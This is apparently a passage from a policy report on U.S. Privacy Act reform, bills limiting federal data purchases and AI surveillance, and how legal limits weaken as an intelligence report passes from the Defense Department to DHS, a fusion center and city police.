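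Privacy impact assessments are often more informative about sharing. The E-Government Act of 2002 requires agencies to conduct one before they buy or develop technology that handles identifiable information, and the assessment must cover how the system shares that information. Agencies usually publish them. But GAO found that OMB hasn't explained how these assessments should deal with AI. The experts thought agencies might be conducting them inconsistently and deploying AI before resolving the privacy problems.

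### Privacy Act reform and limits on buying data

Senator Ron Wyden and three other Democrats introduced the *Privacy Act Modernization Act of 2025* in March 2025. According to his office's *Privacy Act Modernization Act of 2025 One Pager*, agencies could share only the minimum needed for a legally authorized purpose, and a routine use would have to be "appropriate and reasonably necessary". Courts would have more power to stop programs while lawsuits are pending, and people could recover damages for emotional distress, which the Supreme Court refused to allow in *FAA v. Cooper*. The bill would cover any information "reasonably linkable" to a person, so an agency would find it harder to argue that a risk score isn't a record.

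In February 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a broader plan, the *Privacy, Trust, and Effective Government* blueprint. It would eliminate the Privacy Act's broad need-to-know and routine use exceptions, according to Biometric Update's *US lawmaker unveils plan for sweeping overhaul of Privacy Act*. Depending on what replaced the need-to-know exception, the TSA might need a stronger justification to give passengers' names to ICE. MeriTalk's *Trahan Calls for Overhaul of Privacy Act Amid Federal Data Sharing Scrutiny* describes another proposal, to review commercial datasets much as FedRAMP reviews cloud services.

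EPIC (2026) supports the blueprint. In its earlier comments to Trahan, EPIC proposed that agencies get people's written consent before training AI on their information, usually when they first collect it. Consent may not protect people much, because someone who needs food assistance will probably sign whatever is on the form. The blueprint itself calls consent a "procedural checkbox".

These reforms conflict with the administration's order to eliminate information silos, and stricter rules could make it harder to find improper payments. EPIC accepts that the Privacy Act creates friction for agencies but considers the friction necessary.

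Other bills would restrict the personal data that agencies can buy. The *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* has two Democratic and two Republican sponsors in the Senate. According to Congress.wiki, it would protect location, web browsing and search records and require agencies to delete certain information after five years unless they document a need for it, but it could slow some urgent investigations. A House surveillance bill, the *Security And Freedom Enhancement Act of 2026*, includes the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, according to LegiPlex. The House passed an earlier version of the Fourth Amendment act in 2024 over the Biden administration's objections, but it never became law.

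Two House bills from July 2026 would restrict shared surveillance tools. One would stop federal law enforcement agencies from using state or local surveillance equipment or data to get around warrant requirements (PolicySoup's *H.R. 9716*). That might limit what ICE can learn from local license plate readers, but only where a court would require a warrant. The other would bar federal agencies from buying or accessing automated systems that identify, track or record individuals (PolicySoup's *H.R. 9800*). Taken literally, it could end face matching at airport gates, so its sponsors would probably have to narrow it.

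### Limits on AI surveillance

Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026) links the Senate's military AI bills to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Most of the bills focus on weapons, but three would also restrict surveillance.

Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would bar the Defense Department from using AI to monitor or profile people in the United States without an "individualized, articulable legal basis" (quoted in Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*). Unlike OpenAI's contract, the bill would protect tourists and foreign students as well as US persons. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would require senior officials to approve uses such as domestic surveillance and to notify Congress (NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*).

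Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act would come closer than any published AI contract to setting a limit that follows a model from one agency to another. The bill would ban profiling people solely because they exercised constitutional rights, including when the Defense Department gives other federal agencies intelligence support, according to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026). PolicyRisk, which tracks legislation, reports that the bill would also require a court order to track people in the United States with commercial data, and that its bans would cover other federal agencies that receive shared systems.

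These are the sponsors of the main Senate bills and the committees that received them:

| Bill | Sponsors | Committee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Privacy Act Modernization Act | Wyden, Markey, Merkley, Van Hollen | Homeland Security, March 2025 |
| Government Surveillance Reform Act | Wyden, Lee, Warren, Lummis | Judiciary, March 2026 |
| AI Guardrails Act | Slotkin | Armed Services, March 2026 |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Gillibrand | Armed Services, June 2026 |
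| HALO Act | Schiff | Armed Services, June 2026 |

None of the five appears to have become law by early December 2026. Any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse.

The AI limits have a better chance as part of the annual defense bill. In June, Slotkin told NOTUS that she expected her proposal to be in the Senate committee's text. But the committee mostly followed a different bill, by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which is less specific about domestic surveillance (Liang, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). Liang adds that the version the House committee approved left more to the Pentagon. In June, Representative Valerie Foushee submitted an amendment to the House Rules Committee (2026) that would bar the Pentagon from spending money on AI surveillance that violates the Privacy Act or that police would need a warrant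 to conduct.

The full House had passed its version of the NDAA by mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). In a November 17 column, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) was still urging Congress to finish the bill.

### Should Congress or vendors draw the lines?

Slotkin says Congress is "behind in putting left and right limits on the use of AI" (MeriTalk). There are good reasons for Congress to set them. Voters can remove legislators but not an AI company's executives. A statute also applies whichever vendor an agency chooses, and it can bind agencies that never signed a contract.

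Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth agrees that companies shouldn't decide. NOTUS reports that he wants AI "without ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications". The Pentagon says its guidelines already prohibit mass surveillance with AI, according to BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans*. But the Pentagon can rewrite its guidelines, while a law would be much harder to change. Liang reports that the president told the Pentagon in a June 5 memorandum to rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons.

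Vendors have a reasonable case too. Companies can usually choose what to sell, and an AI developer may know better than its customer where a model is unreliable. It can also act long before Congress does. If a competitor will do the work, a vendor's refusal doesn't decide government policy, but it may not protect the public much either. If every leading vendor refused, the government would have a stronger complaint that private companies were setting policy.

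The government also has more reason to object when a vendor cuts off a system during an operation than when it refuses a use before signing a contract. A sensible arrangement would let vendors refuse uses in advance but limit how they can interfere later. Neither rule would control what happens to a report after the customer sends it to someone else. A vendor has no authority over a city police department, so Congress or a state legislature would have to set any limit that binds the police directly.

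### The machine shop case, step by step

While the Defense analyst still has the report, every limit applies. The contract bans deliberate surveillance of Americans, the department's manual restricts what it may keep and share, and the Privacy Act may cover the report. The best protection is still to leave the owner's name out of the report, because that doesn't depend on what later recipients do. The Senate's intelligence bill would write into law a policy requiring each intelligence agency to have procedures for handling requests for withheld names.

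When the Defense Department sends the report to Homeland Security, the Privacy Act still binds both departments, and intelligence staff at both must follow procedures under Executive Order 12333. The vendor's license doesn't bind Homeland Security, because Homeland Security never signed it and hasn't used the model. A contract term on onward sharing could restore the license's limits by requiring Homeland Security to accept them before receiving the report. An originator-control marking would let the Defense Department decide whether anyone else receives it. The HALO Act might also apply, since the report is arguably intelligence support to another federal agency, but the act's ban on profiling people for exercising their rights wouldn't protect someone named in it for selling aircraft parts.

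Homeland Security then sends the report to the fusion center. State law and the center's privacy policy now apply, and 28 CFR Part 23 restricts entering the owner's name in a criminal intelligence database. The Privacy Act and the federal intelligence procedures no longer govern what the center's state employees do with the report. Homeland Security could keep some control by sending the report only to that center, instead of posting it on HSIN-Intel, and by requiring the center to ask before forwarding it. Few people would then have copies, so a leak would be easier to trace.

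By the time the city police read the report, most of the federal limits no longer apply. The originator has also lost any control it had, unless the police agreed to respect it. The Fourth Amendment still applies, but it generally allows officers to watch a shop from a public street. It also lets them stop a driver for a real traffic violation even if they have another motive, as the Supreme Court held in *Whren v. United States* (1996).

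A state law could restore the ban on surveillance by forbidding police to use a federal intelligence report to monitor someone without reasonable suspicion of a crime. It could also require officers to record any intelligence report that led to a stop. If police charged the person they stopped, a defense lawyer who obtained that record could ask how the person's name got into the report.
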